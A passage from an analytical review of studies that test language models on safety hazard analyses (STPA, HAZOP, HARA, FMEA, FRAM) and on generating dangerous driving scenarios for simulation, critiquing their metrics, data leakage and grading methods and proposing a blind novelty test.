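The human analysts had listed four UCAs for the brake command. The table shows which of them have a counterpart in the question-and-answer examples that Qi and colleagues published.

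| UCA in the human analysis | One-off simplex | Recurring simplex | Recurring duplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brake command when needed | Yes | No | Yes, added by the engineers |
| Brake command with no collision risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brake command too late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braking too long or too short | No | Only as braking force | Only as braking force |

The brake examples do not fully support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that both recurring schemes found everything in the human analyses and more. In the recurring simplex run, ChatGPT listed five ways braking could be late, wrong or too weak, but not a complete failure to brake. In the duplex run, ChatGPT again omitted that failure, and the engineers added it.

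The last row depends on a loose match. Qi and colleagues paired "too long or too short" with an item about braking too hard or too gently, which is a different fault. ChatGPT had suggested a closer match in the duplex run, where the brakes stay on after the danger has passed and the car stops unexpectedly in traffic. The engineers' revised list has no separate entry for this, although they mention brake duration when they sum up the step.

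ChatGPT's suggestions for the electricity system were better candidates for additions to the human analysis. The human analysts had listed six UCAs for the command that demands extra capacity. In the recurring simplex run, ChatGPT also suggested that a local controller might raise the load while the central one was trying to reduce it, that badly planned price changes might cause instability, and that an outsider might tamper with the commands. Qi and colleagues write that the expert team should consider all three. The original analysts may have left out tampering on purpose, since companies often analyse security separately, but the omission of conflicting commands looks like an oversight.

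The duplex result for this system is weaker evidence about ChatGPT. The revised list has ten UCAs, and one of them repeats an entry from the published human analysis word for word. The control structure that the engineers gave ChatGPT also came from that analysis. The engineers therefore seem to have had the reference list available while they worked, and people who know the answers will naturally include them when they revise a list. A fair test of this scheme would need engineers who had never seen the reference list.

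ChatGPT's answers also changed when the engineers reworded or repeated a question. Every such comparison therefore depends partly on which answer the researchers happened to get, and a second run might include a UCA that the first one missed.

### More correct items or fewer wrong ones

Qi and colleagues also tested whether better prompts help. They took 38 control actions from three versions of the electricity system's control diagram and asked ChatGPT for the UCAs of each action using three prompts. The first was a plain question. The second was a general prompt telling ChatGPT to act as a safety expert and give specific answers without repetition. The third was written for STPA and named the sender, the command and the receiver, and required every type of UCA with its context and the hazard it leads to.

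This produced 114 lists. For each list, the researchers counted the correct UCAs and calculated validity. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two prompts were equally good.

| Comparison | Correct UCAs per control action | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt against plain question | 1.3 more (p = 0.11) | 3 points higher (p = 0.17) |
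| STPA prompt against plain question | 0.2 fewer (p = 0.92) | 9 points higher (p < 0.001) |
| STPA prompt against general prompt | 1.5 fewer (p = 0.04) | 6 points higher (p = 0.003) |

The STPA prompt made ChatGPT's lists more reliable but shorter. It produced 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than the general prompt, or 57 fewer over the 38 control actions. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 3 per action. Qi and colleagues suspect that the tighter instructions made ChatGPT more conservative.

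The STPA prompt is the better choice for an engineer who wants a tidy first draft. Someone looking for forgotten hazards might prefer the general prompt and accept more wrong items, because a wrong item takes some time to review, while a missing one may stay hidden until an accident. The experiment does not settle which prompt is better for that purpose, because it counted correct UCAs whether or not the human analysts already had them. Some of the 57 also probably repeat one another, since the three diagrams describe the same system.

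A related experiment varied the amount of detail in the control diagrams for both systems and found no significant effect on the number of correct UCAs per action or on validity. This is weak evidence that detail makes no difference, because the simplest diagrams contained only five control actions in total and the results are compatible with a difference of two UCAs per action in either direction.

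### The argument for combining the two

These experiments are based on an argument for using people and models together. Qi and colleagues sort risks into four groups, according to whether the safety analysts know of them and whether the model can identify them.

| | The model knows | The model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The analysts know** | Common hazards that standards already cover | Hazards that are new or specific to this system |
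| **The analysts do not know** | Well-known hazards that the analysts overlooked | Hazards unknown to both |

In this report, the bottom left is added coverage and the bottom right is the shared blind spot. The model has broad general knowledge and the analysts know the particular system, so each can fill some of the other's gaps. Qi and colleagues expect the shared blind spot to shrink as both improve.

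The argument is sound as far as it goes, since adding correct items to a list cannot make the list less complete. Its practical importance depends on how many correct items the model found that the experts missed (the bottom-left group). Comparing the model's output with a reference list does not measure this, because recall is the top-left group divided by the whole top row. Counting the bottom-left group requires someone to check the unmatched items, as in studies where experts grade every suggestion. Neither method can count the items that both the model and the experts missed (the bottom-right group).

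### Correct answers that count as errors

Raeisdanaei and colleagues encountered the problem of unmatched items when they tested GPT-4o on examples from the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide by two of the method's leading developers. The handbook links each hazard to the losses it can cause. The team gave the model 75 hazard-loss pairs and checked whether it linked the same pairs as the handbook.

Recall was 100% for all five systems. Precision was also 100% for an aircraft and a car, but only 50% for a radiotherapy machine, where the model linked eight hazard-loss pairs and the handbook links four. The team re-examined the pairs counted as errors. One linked the hazard that a non-patient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". That link is plainly right, but the handbook lacks it. Counting it as correct would raise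 precision from 50% to 63% and F1 from 67% to 77%, without any change in the model's answers.

Perfect recall alone is also weak evidence of skill, because a program that answers "yes" for every pair achieves it. In the military aviation example, the published scores imply that the model linked all 21 pairs, 19 of which are also linked in the handbook, so such a program would have had the same F1, 95%.

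In the larger test, on the aircraft's wheel brakes, people familiar with STPA graded the output directly. They rated 39 of the 50 UCAs correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

That figure is hard to accept because all 22 scenarios about hazards from outside the brake example counted as correct and useful, including the satellite that cannot send its data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario may link directly to a hazard, without a UCA. But they had defined an incorrect scenario as one unrelated to the system or its environment, and a satellite is unrelated to wheel brakes. If all 22 count as incorrect, validity drops to 54%.

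Many of the remaining scenarios may add little either. The first five published scenarios follow the first five hazards in the prompt, in the same order, with a failure added to each. For example, the prompt listed loss of airframe integrity as a hazard, and the model returned a scenario in which a wing fails and the airframe loses its integrity. This is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer and has no clear connection to the brakes. The UCAs are more specific. For example, one is that the automatic brake does not operate during an emergency landing.

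### Where "20% more hazardous scenarios" comes from

Comparing two teams does not require a perfect reference list. In *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues report one such comparison, in which language models at Qualcomm, the chip maker, identified 20% more hazardous scenarios for an emergency brake than manual methods did, a figure that sounds like added coverage.

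The 20% figure comes from *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) and is the difference between two separate groups of four engineers who carried out a HARA of the same brake. One group worked by hand. The other used a generative AI tool that proposed functions, malfunctions, hazardous scenarios, risk ratings and safety goals, and the engineers reviewed and corrected its output at every step. The survey's summary leaves out this supervision.

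Abbaspour and colleagues report that the group with the tool identified 20% more hazards on average than the manual group, and that coverage was 100% with the tool and 80% without it. These figures do not quite agree, because 100 is 25% more than 80. The list made with the tool contains 18 hazardous scenarios. If the manual group found 15, the increase would be exactly 20% and the manual group's coverage would be 83%, close to the reported 80%. But the paper does not include the manual group's list, so readers cannot see which hazards were extra or whether any of them mattered.

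The count also depends on how finely the engineers divided the scenarios. Two of the 18 describe a driver who comes to ignore warnings, one because they last too long and the other because they are false, and both lead to the same safety goal. The 18 scenarios led to 12 safety goals, two of which were rated as needing only ordinary quality management. A group that described the same dangers more broadly would have had a shorter list and, by this measure, lower coverage.

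Even if all the extra scenarios were real, comparing one pair of teams could not show that the model was the reason for them. At the halfway point of the British defence competition, contractor 1 had listed 15% more hazards than contractor 2, and neither had a language model. The tool also applied HAZOP guidewords such as "no", "early" and "late" to every function of the brake. If the manual group used guidewords less thoroughly, the gain came from listing every combination, which a spreadsheet could also do.

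The list may still have been incomplete despite its 100% coverage. The tool produced 19 malfunctions, and one of them, braking that stops too late, has no hazardous scenario. The engineers may have judged it harmless, but they give no reason. Qi and colleagues' revised list also had no separate entry for this danger.

Another problem with the brake's requirements is that the system must begin braking within 0.3 seconds of predicting an imminent collision, but must also warn the driver at least 2 seconds before it brakes. When a pedestrian steps out suddenly, it cannot do both. If it waits the full 2 seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels about 56 metres before it slows down. One of the 18 scenarios covers late braking in general, but none mentions this cause, and one of the safety goals repeats the 2-second rule. If the manual group had noticed the conflict and listed it, the other group's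 coverage should have been below 100%. The conflict may therefore be a real example of something both groups missed.

The analyses differed much more in time than in coverage. The manual analysis took 100 hours and the assisted one took 20. Speed is therefore a better-supported reason than coverage to use such a tool, provided that the engineers did not save time by checking less carefully.

### Reference lists that the model may have read

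Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their test material is public and that GPT-4o may have learned from it. This problem, called training-data leakage, affects any comparison with a published reference list. A model trained on the finished analysis can repeat parts of it without doing the analysis, so its recall will be high for the published system and may be much lower for a new one.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues say that most of the output was new compared with the handbook examples in the prompt. This shows that the model did not simply copy the prompt, but it may already have read the rest of the handbook, or the many courses and papers that use the same wheel brake example.

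The same concern applies to Qi and colleagues, who took their reference lists from studies published in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They discuss several threats to their conclusions, including biased judgements of correctness and small samples, but not this one. Emergency brakes are an especially risky choice because so much has been written about them, which is why Nouri and colleagues chose a steering function instead.

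Leakage distorts some measures more than others. It raises recall directly, because items memorised from the reference list count as matches. It does not make false items true or supply hazards that nobody has published, but it can make added coverage look like original thinking. For example, a model may suggest a hazard that is missing from the reference list but appears in another published analysis of emergency brakes. The engineers gain a real hazard but learn little about how the model would perform on a machine that nobody has analysed.

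Some evidence suggests that language models perform worse on cases unlike the examples they are given. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024) reviewed 18 HAZOP programs in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* and found only two that used AI. One of these, SALUS HAZOP AI, runs on a language model, and they report that it becomes less accurate when the user departs from the examples provided. They base this on demonstrations and user feedback rather than a controlled test.

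The obvious remedy is to use reference lists that have never been public. Chemical companies have thousands of these, but rarely release them. Liang and Sin, at the Technical University of Denmark, cite the shortage of industrial reference data as their reason for comparing models and workflows with one another instead. They look at consistency, completeness and practical usefulness, and rely on experts' qualitative judgement. This can help an engineer choose between two workflows, but it cannot show what share of a real plant's hazards either one finds. Consistency doesn't rule out omissions, because a workflow can miss the same hazard every time.

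An easier remedy would be to alter a published system before the test, for example by removing a valve or reversing a flow, and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. A model that still lists hazards for a valve that was removed is probably reproducing a memorized analysis.

### How old the tested models are

Most of these results, including those published in journals in 2025 and 2026, come from models that are now at least two years old.

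| Study | Model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | ChatGPT, as of 2023 | Published STPA studies from 2018 and 2021 |
| Abbaspour and colleagues | Generative AI tool, 2024 | A second group of engineers |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o, released in 2024 | *STPA Handbook*, 2018 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA and Gemini | Expert worksheet for one piping diagram |

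The low validity that Lee and colleagues found should therefore not be taken as a limit on current models. Such findings can date quickly. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation on an MIT website, reports that in June 2024 ChatGPT could not produce a single hazard for a satellite that met the handbook's definition. When told to try again, it gave a fault in the onboard processor, which is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a dangerous state of the whole satellite. Two years later, Tetteh and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write complete STPA analyses inside a tool that checks their form.

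That is progress in following the method, but it does not repeat the comparisons in the table. Wu and colleagues tested nine recent models against industrial HARAs, but their prompts supplied the malfunctions, so the models did not have to find them. The most useful repeat would be to give a 2026 model Lee and colleagues' piping diagram and count the valid scenarios it produces, both those on the experts' worksheet and those missing from it.

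Larger benchmarks are starting to appear. Ioannis Dokas, who had earlier tested ChatGPT on STPA with two colleagues, published a benchmark of language models for hazard analysis in *Safety Science* in 2026. A shared benchmark lets researchers compare models on equal terms, which the separate case studies do not. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that safety engineering is hard to evaluate this way, although benchmarks have driven rapid progress in other uses of AI.

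The objection becomes stronger as models improve. When a model is much less capable than the experts, most of its unmatched items are probably mistakes, and a score based on the experts' list will rank models in roughly the right order. Once a model regularly finds real hazards that the experts missed, those hazards lower its score. Benchmark designers could avoid this by having independent engineers check every unmatched item and adding the real hazards to the reference list, but each new model would produce more items to check.

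## Experts grading the suggestions one by one

Researchers do not need a reference list if every item on a model's list is checked. Several groups have given a model's output to specialists, who marked what was useful, useless or wrong. A correct hazard then counts as correct even if nobody had written it down before. This grading measures whether the suggestions are valid. It can also measure how much they add to what the graders already knew, but only if the graders recorded that knowledge before reading the suggestions.

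### Seventy-eight answers about a water heater

Diemert and Weber, both experienced users of STPA, graded the 78 answers that the January 2023 version of ChatGPT gave to their guideword questions about three water heaters. Working separately, they gave every word of the answers one of three labels. "Correct and useful" text helped an analyst decide whether the combination in the question could lead to the dangerous event. "Correct but not useful" text was true but repetitive or beside the point. "Incorrect" text contained a false statement or a bad inference, or could mislead the analyst. They then discussed their differences and could change their labels. If one still found a passage useful and the other found it incorrect, they left it out of the count.

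| Heater | Answers | With something correct and useful | With something incorrect | Share of all words incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 (83%) | 3 (50%) | 11% |
| With valves | 28 | 20 (71%) | 14 (50%) | 17% |
| With valves and a heat exchanger | 44 | 25 (57%) | 29 (66%) | 36% |
| All three | 78 | 50 (64%) | 46 (59%) | 27% |

The percentages here follow the published counts, and two of them differ slightly from the printed ones.

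At least 18 of the 78 answers contained both useful and incorrect text, and only 32 contained no error. One question was whether the water could exceed 90 °C if the controller opened the inflow valve too early. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. It does, because incoming water cools the tank. An engineer who accepted ChatGPT's claim could overlook the opposite fault, a valve that stays shut while the heater runs.

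The answers got worse as the heater became more complicated, but the evidence for this trend is weaker than the table suggests. The 83% for the simplest heater comes from only six answers, and one more failure would have made it 67%. Diemert and Weber's significance tests also treat each word as a separate observation, even though whole sentences usually received one label. Averages per answer are more reliable, and they also show a decline. Between the second heater and the third, the average number of incorrect words per answer rose from 20 to 42, and the number of useful words fell from 52 to 33.

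The 64% is the share of answers with some useful text, not the share that identified a hazard. Each question could be answered yes or no, and a correct "no" earned the same label as a correct "yes". Diemert and Weber had no earlier human analysis to compare the answers with, so they could not check whether the model had found hazards that analysts missed. Every question also named the dangerous event in advance.

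ChatGPT suggested that the water heater's tank might freeze, but stopped once the description included the statement that there were no other dangerous events. The same description assumes that the surroundings are above 0 °C and the incoming water is at 5 °C or more. The tank cannot freeze under those assumptions, so a strict grader would have to mark the suggestion incorrect. But a heater in an unheated holiday home can freeze in winter, and an engineer who read the suggestion might ask whether the assumption about the surroundings holds for every house where the heater will be installed. Diemert and Weber make the similar point that an answer that looks wrong may expose an unstated assumption or an ambiguity in the description.

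The experts' labels also undervalue other material. ChatGPT often recommended safeguards, which the experts marked as not useful because the question was about causes. They also found that reading the model's reasons, including the bad ones, led them to ideas that were in none of the answers, and the labels did not record those ideas.

### What counts as one suggestion

Later researchers kept the three labels but applied them to different things. Raeisdanaei and colleagues labelled whole unsafe control actions (UCAs) and rated 78% of them correct and useful. They also summarise a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, who tested GPT-4 on STPA and found about half of its output correct. That team included one control action in each prompt, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that this kept the model from taking the whole system into account. Their argument is plausible, but the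 two studies also used different models and graders, so the gap in results cannot be attributed to the prompt alone.

The unit being graded affects the results as much as the model does. Across the same 78 answers in Diemert and Weber's data, just over a third of the words were correct and useful, 41% of the answers were free of errors, and 64% contained something useful. Lee and colleagues reported that 19% to 37% of HAZOP scenarios were valid, but their unit was a whole worksheet scenario, which a single wrong consequence could make invalid.

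Graders can also reject an item for its form. The *STPA Handbook* requires a hazard to name the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, the presentation about a satellite, the graders rejected every hazard ChatGPT offered because none complied with the handbook's definition or wording. One was a failure of the onboard processor to carry out commands correctly. This doesn't qualify as a hazard because it describes a part rather than the state of the satellite, but it is a real cause that an analyst would want to list two steps later in the same method. An engineer who uses a model to look for omissions should therefore record separately whether each item is true and whether it is in the right place.

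### Product hazards judged as whole lists

Experts from outside the research team did the grading in a study of consumer products. For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams used the US register of product recalls to choose six types of product with documented dangers: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 how each product could fail or injure someone. They then asked it to build a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a number for ranking the failures. In further prompts, they asked for safety measures and advice.

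Thirteen product safety professionals returned 24 assessments, none for the bath toys. They rated each part of the output from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Part of the output | Mean rating | Rated good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes: completeness | 3.38 | 79% |
| Failure modes: correctness | 3.25 | 71% |
| Safety measures: completeness | 3.13 | 71% |
| Severity scores | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 | 30% |
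| Detection scores | 2.30 | 35% |

The experts rated the lists of failures up to a full point higher than the numbers attached to them. One objected that ChatGPT had given poor drainage in a dehumidifier a severity of only 5, although a leak can flood a house. Others found the likelihoods too high and could not see where any of the numbers came from. Rating severity requires predicting the physical consequences of a failure, and Collier and colleagues show that ChatGPT 3.5 was weak at this. When they asked how tall a 150 cm person would be when standing on a 3 cm high strawberry, it answered 153 cm, failing to account for the person's weight crushing the strawberry.

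This is better for finding hazards than the reverse would be, because engineers can correct a bad severity score on a listed hazard but will not score a hazard that is missing. The individual comments are less encouraging than the averages. One reviewer noticed that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that inspectors must examine it regularly.

The reviewer could notice that the pressure vessel was missing only because they already had it in mind. In effect, each expert rated completeness by comparing ChatGPT's list with an unwritten list of their own, so the 3.38 resembles a rough measure of recall. A failure that neither the expert nor ChatGPT thought of would not have lowered the score.

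The survey included a question about whether anything was surprising, which is the closest any of these studies came to a question about novelty. Some reviewers were surprised by the number of failures on the list, and one by the inclusion of failed safety devices. But reviewers can be surprised that a machine produced something even if they had not overlooked it themselves. Collier and colleagues doubt that the output was new, because they judge that the hazards were typically well-publicised ones that federal agencies had already announced. This is unsurprising, since the products were chosen from a recall register.

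Collier and colleagues then put the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. The lists partly overlapped, and each contained some helpful items that the others lacked, along with some invalid ones. A combined list would have covered more, but they found merging the lists by hand very laborious.

### Correct items that do not add up to a system

Grading items one by one has a further weakness, which shows in work on methods that depend on connections. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out risk assessments alone, using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). In FRAM, analysts describe a piece of work as a set of functions and record what each one takes in, produces and depends on. They then look for ways ordinary variations in several functions could combine to cause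 an accident, even though nothing has failed.

For example, a hospital patient can receive a tenfold overdose of a drug given by drip when the pharmacy delivers it a little late, the nurse prepares the drip in a hurry, and the colleague who should check the dose is busy with someone else. Each of these events happens every week and does no harm on its own.

Kaya and colleagues found that ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers than Gemini and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model used systems thinking or followed up on what it had written in response to earlier prompts. In the hospital example, a model with these weaknesses might list the late delivery, the hurry and the missing check as three separate items. A grader would mark all three correct, so validity would be 100% even though the list omitted the dangerous combination.

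A stand-alone test is harder for a model than interactive use, where a person can carry results from one step to the next when the model does not. *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, 2025) explored interactive use, with safety professionals prompting ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later Gemini). This is closer to how an engineer would use a model, but it makes the person's contribution harder to separate from the model's, because a professional who asks what happens when a late delivery coincides with a busy checker has already found the hazard.

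### When the experts also correct the output

The same difficulty affects the highest scores in this group. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) used ChatGPT to analyse the risks of a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. ChatGPT proposed hazards and suggested how reliable each safety function needed to be, on a scale from a to e. That level depends on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Experts reviewed the proposals, and ChatGPT revised them.

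After these rounds, the results agreed completely with the established analyses of all four machines. Average scores out of 5 were 4.7 for accuracy, 4.8 for usability and 4.95 for time efficiency. The agreement shows that experts can steer ChatGPT to a correct analysis. It is weak evidence of what ChatGPT would have found without them, because anyone who keeps correcting a draft can make it match the right answer.

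The title refers to Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out the answers with a hoof and stopped when the questioner's posture relaxed. Iyenghar uses the name for output that looks correct but has no real problem-solving behind it, and presents expert oversight as the protection. Oversight does protect the finished analysis, but it is a questionable test of the model, because repeated feedback from people who know the subject is close to the conditions under which Hans performed best.

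Iyenghar also reports that ChatGPT identified additional scenarios and edge cases. These are the most promising candidates for added coverage in any of the graded studies, because each machine already had an established analysis. To count them as added coverage, we would need to know that ChatGPT produced them without a hint from an expert and that the original analysts had not considered and dismissed them.

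Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium applied this method to other tasks. Fulford and colleagues had system experts review their HAZOP of the portable drinking-water unit for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Separating coverage from accuracy is sensible because a short list of obvious deviations could be accurate but cover little. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, compared hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements written by models with those of experienced engineers for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon sees the models as an aid to documentation, traceability and the transfer of knowledge. These are real benefits, but models could provide them without showing an engineer any new hazards.

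### How graders miscount new hazards

A model's suggestions can score high on validity without adding any hazards that the human analysts missed. Qi and colleagues counted correct UCAs whether or not the analysts already had them, and the graders in the studies above did much the same. To count new hazards, graders need to finish their own list before they see the model's. Otherwise, they have to judge in hindsight whether they would have thought of an item, which is difficult because almost any item seems obvious after they have read it.

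The graders also need to be blind to which items came from a machine. A grader who distrusts language models may dismiss an odd suggestion that they would have discussed if a senior colleague had made it. A grader who is impressed by the models may be too lenient.

Even blind graders can reject a real hazard because they have no experience with it. An engineer who had never worked with hot oil would find the steam explosion in the New South Wales refinery study far-fetched. An unworkable remedy can also lead graders to dismiss a real danger. One of Collier and colleagues' reviewers complained of advice to build eye protection into a hammer. The advice is silly, but the danger is well documented. A study that Collier and colleagues cite found 55 patients with eye injuries from hammers over four years, six of whom lost the sight of the affected eye.

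These mistakes matter most for items missing from the experts' list, which are the ones of interest here. Suppose a model suggests 50 such items, of which 10 are real hazards and 40 are false. If graders accept half of the real ones and a tenth of the false ones, they will report nine new hazards. That total is close to the correct ten, but four of the nine are false, and the graders have rejected five real hazards. Graders make fewer mistakes on hazards the experts did list, because an expert who has listed a hazard will usually recognise it. False items rarely match anything on the experts' list, so nearly all the false items that graders accept are counted as new hazards.

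### A blind test of novelty

None of these studies is known to have used both a list that human analysts wrote beforehand and graders who didn't know where each item came from. Diemert and Weber graded their own experiment without a prior list. Collier and colleagues' experts read ChatGPT's list before writing anything, and their comments about "the AI" show that they knew its source. Raeisdanaei and colleagues shuffled the items before grading, but a model had written all of them, so shuffling could not hide their source. The experts in Iyenghar's study knew they were correcting ChatGPT. Seldon's comparison includes a set of analyses by experienced engineers, which meets one of the two conditions, and could be extended into a blind count.

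A test that met the conditions might run as follows.

1. Choose a system whose design and hazard analysis have never been public, so that the model cannot have learned the answers.
2. Have two teams of engineers analyse it separately. Each team also records the hazards that it considered and dismissed. Both teams hand in their lists before anyone runs the model.
3. Run the model with prompts fixed in advance. The prompts leave the list of hazards open, and nobody edits the output.
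4. Have an editor, who takes no part in the grading, rewrite every item from both teams and the model in the same style and merge the duplicates. The editor adds some false hazards that sound plausible and some real ones, taken from confidential accident reports, that appear on none of the lists. Then the editor shuffles everything.
5. Have engineers from neither team mark each item as real, false or undecided, with a reason. They have the drawings and can ask for more information. Undecided items go to a specialist in that kind of equipment.
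6. Only then, reveal the sources. A real item from the model counts as added coverage if the first team neither listed nor dismissed it.

The planted items show how far to trust the graders. Let s be the share of the planted real hazards that they accept and f the share of the planted false ones. If the model has U items that the first team did not consider, and the graders accept A of these, the number of real ones is approximately

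N = (A − fU) / (s − f).

In the example above, U is 50, A is 9, s is 0.5 and f is 0.1, which gives (9 − 5) / 0.4, or 10, the true number. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. The estimate depends on how accurately s and f are measured. If s is observed to be 0.5 with 20 planted real hazards, its true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, which would put N between 7 and 20. The formula also assumes that the planted hazards are about as hard to recognise as the model's own, which the editor can aim for but not guarantee.

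The second team's items keep graders from assuming that an unfamiliar hazard came from the model. The team also provides a standard of comparison, since any new reviewer will find something. At the halfway point of the British defence competition, the second contractor's list contained 18 hazards that the first contractor had missed. If a model added three real hazards to the first team's list and the second team added 18, the engineers would do better to pay for the second team. If the model added 15, including six that the second team had also missed, they would have good reason to use both.

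## Driving scenarios tested in simulation

Engineers who doubt a suggested driving hazard can stage it in a simulator and see whether an automated car crashes, instead of relying on a grader's opinion. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes language models that generate rare vehicle paths and scene layouts for such tests. A crash shows that the scenario is dangerous for that car, but most of the published scores do not measure whether human analysts had already listed the danger.

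### From a sentence to a test run

Test engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *LeGEND* (2024). A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity that can vary. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, and a simulator can run only concrete scenarios. The table shows an invented example at each stage.

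| Stage | A pedestrian hidden by a parked van |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A car drives along a street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| Logical scenario | Car's speed: 30 to 50 km/h. Pedestrian's speed: 1 to 3 m/s. Distance at which the pedestrian appears: 5 to 40 m |
| Concrete scenario | 50 km/h, 1.5 m/s, 15 m |
| Simulator run | The car brakes but hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h |
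| Safety score | Time to collision of 1.1 seconds when the pedestrian appears |

The car in this example takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h it travels 7 metres before braking and another 12 metres while braking, so it cannot stop within 15 metres.

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap closes, here 15 metres at 13.9 m/s. Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025), in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, an early version of *From Words to Collisions*, give the formula for one car behind another:

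TTC = (x₁ − x₂ − L) / (v₂ − v₁),

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the car in front, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car behind, and L is the length of a car.

The time-to-collision score helps to rank scenarios but cannot replace running them. If the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead of the car, the score is only 1.4 seconds, yet the car stops a metre short of the pedestrian. If a child runs out at 3 m/s, 15 metres ahead of the car, the score is 1.1 seconds, as before. But a car 1.8 metres wide, passing a metre from the van, would arrive after the child had crossed its path. The slower pedestrian is in more danger here, and an engineer who tested only fast pedestrians would miss this.

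One sentence therefore covers thousands of possible runs, and a program has to search for the dangerous ones. Tang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps the concrete scenarios that bring vehicles closest together, make the car change its acceleration most often, or differ most from the rest. It then swaps vehicles between these scenarios, alters their values and runs them again.

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) narrows the ranges instead. After every ten runs, the program resets each range to the mean of the values that led to crashes, plus or minus one standard deviation. If the van example had produced crashes at 6, 10 and 14 metres, the range would shrink from 5–40 metres to 6–14 metres. Later runs would then crash more often, but none would test whether the car loses track of a pedestrian 35 metres away.

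### Where the language model comes in

A language model can work at any of these stages, and the stage limits what it can add. In ChatScene, GPT-4 writes the sentences. Zhang and colleagues took eight base scenarios from a public driving competition, such as an obstacle on a straight road or a vehicle running a red light, and had the model write five versions of each. The model then split each version into behaviour, road layout and starting positions, and a program looked up stored code for each part. For every version and route, the program ran 50 simulations against a stand-in driver and kept the two worst crashes.

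When Zhang and colleagues retrained the stand-in driver on the resulting scenarios, its collision rate on routes not used in training fell from 56% to 4%, compared with 14% after training on scenarios from the best older generator.

In LeGEND, the functional scenarios come from 20 American accident reports, and GPT-4 only translates them into code. It first reduces each report to a sequence of actions, such as one car swerving left and another braking. A version that skipped this step found only two types of collision instead of 11. In the tests, Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, controls the most passive vehicle. Ten graduate students who checked a sample of the translations mostly approved of them, but noticed that GPT-4 sometimes added actions when the report was vague.

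Other researchers start from recorded traffic. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 485 scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company, and a language model that helps decide which of the surrounding vehicles should attack the automated car. The model writes a scoring function to choose the attackers, reads how often they caused a crash, and revises the function. A separate traffic forecasting model then proposes likely paths for the attacker, and the program picks the one most likely to end in a collision.

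In *Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a neural network trained on recorded traffic produces ordinary scenes. A language model reads a description of a scene and sets the weight given to aims such as a short time to collision, a small sideways gap or sharp steering. A program then adjusts the vehicles' paths accordingly.

Gao and colleagues mainly tested whether models can recognise danger. They gave three models 100 simulated crashes and asked which vehicle the car had hit. With plain coordinates, the models were right less than 25% of the time. With positions relative to the car, accuracy rose to about 75%. It passed 90% only when the prompt included the time to collision and the remaining distances, by which point ordinary code had done most of the analysis. They also asked GPT-4o how to turn one safe scene into a crash, and it succeeded after several attempts at the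 prompt. Replaying about 6,000 recorded scenes had already produced roughly 1,000 crashes.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes the most recent of these systems, a loop developed at the University of York that runs on a laptop and tests a mobile robot. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

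1. One model proposes four layouts of tiles and obstacles, using descriptions of the room, the robot and its safety requirements.
2. A second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it. The researchers chose a different model as critic because the first one was too ready to approve its own work.
3. The simulator runs each layout 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts.
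5. Otherwise, the model receives short descriptions of recent layouts and has to propose something different.

The table gives the main result of each study.

| Study | Simulator and tested driver | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | CARLA; three drivers trained by trial and error | 83% of runs ended in a collision | 68% for the best older generator |
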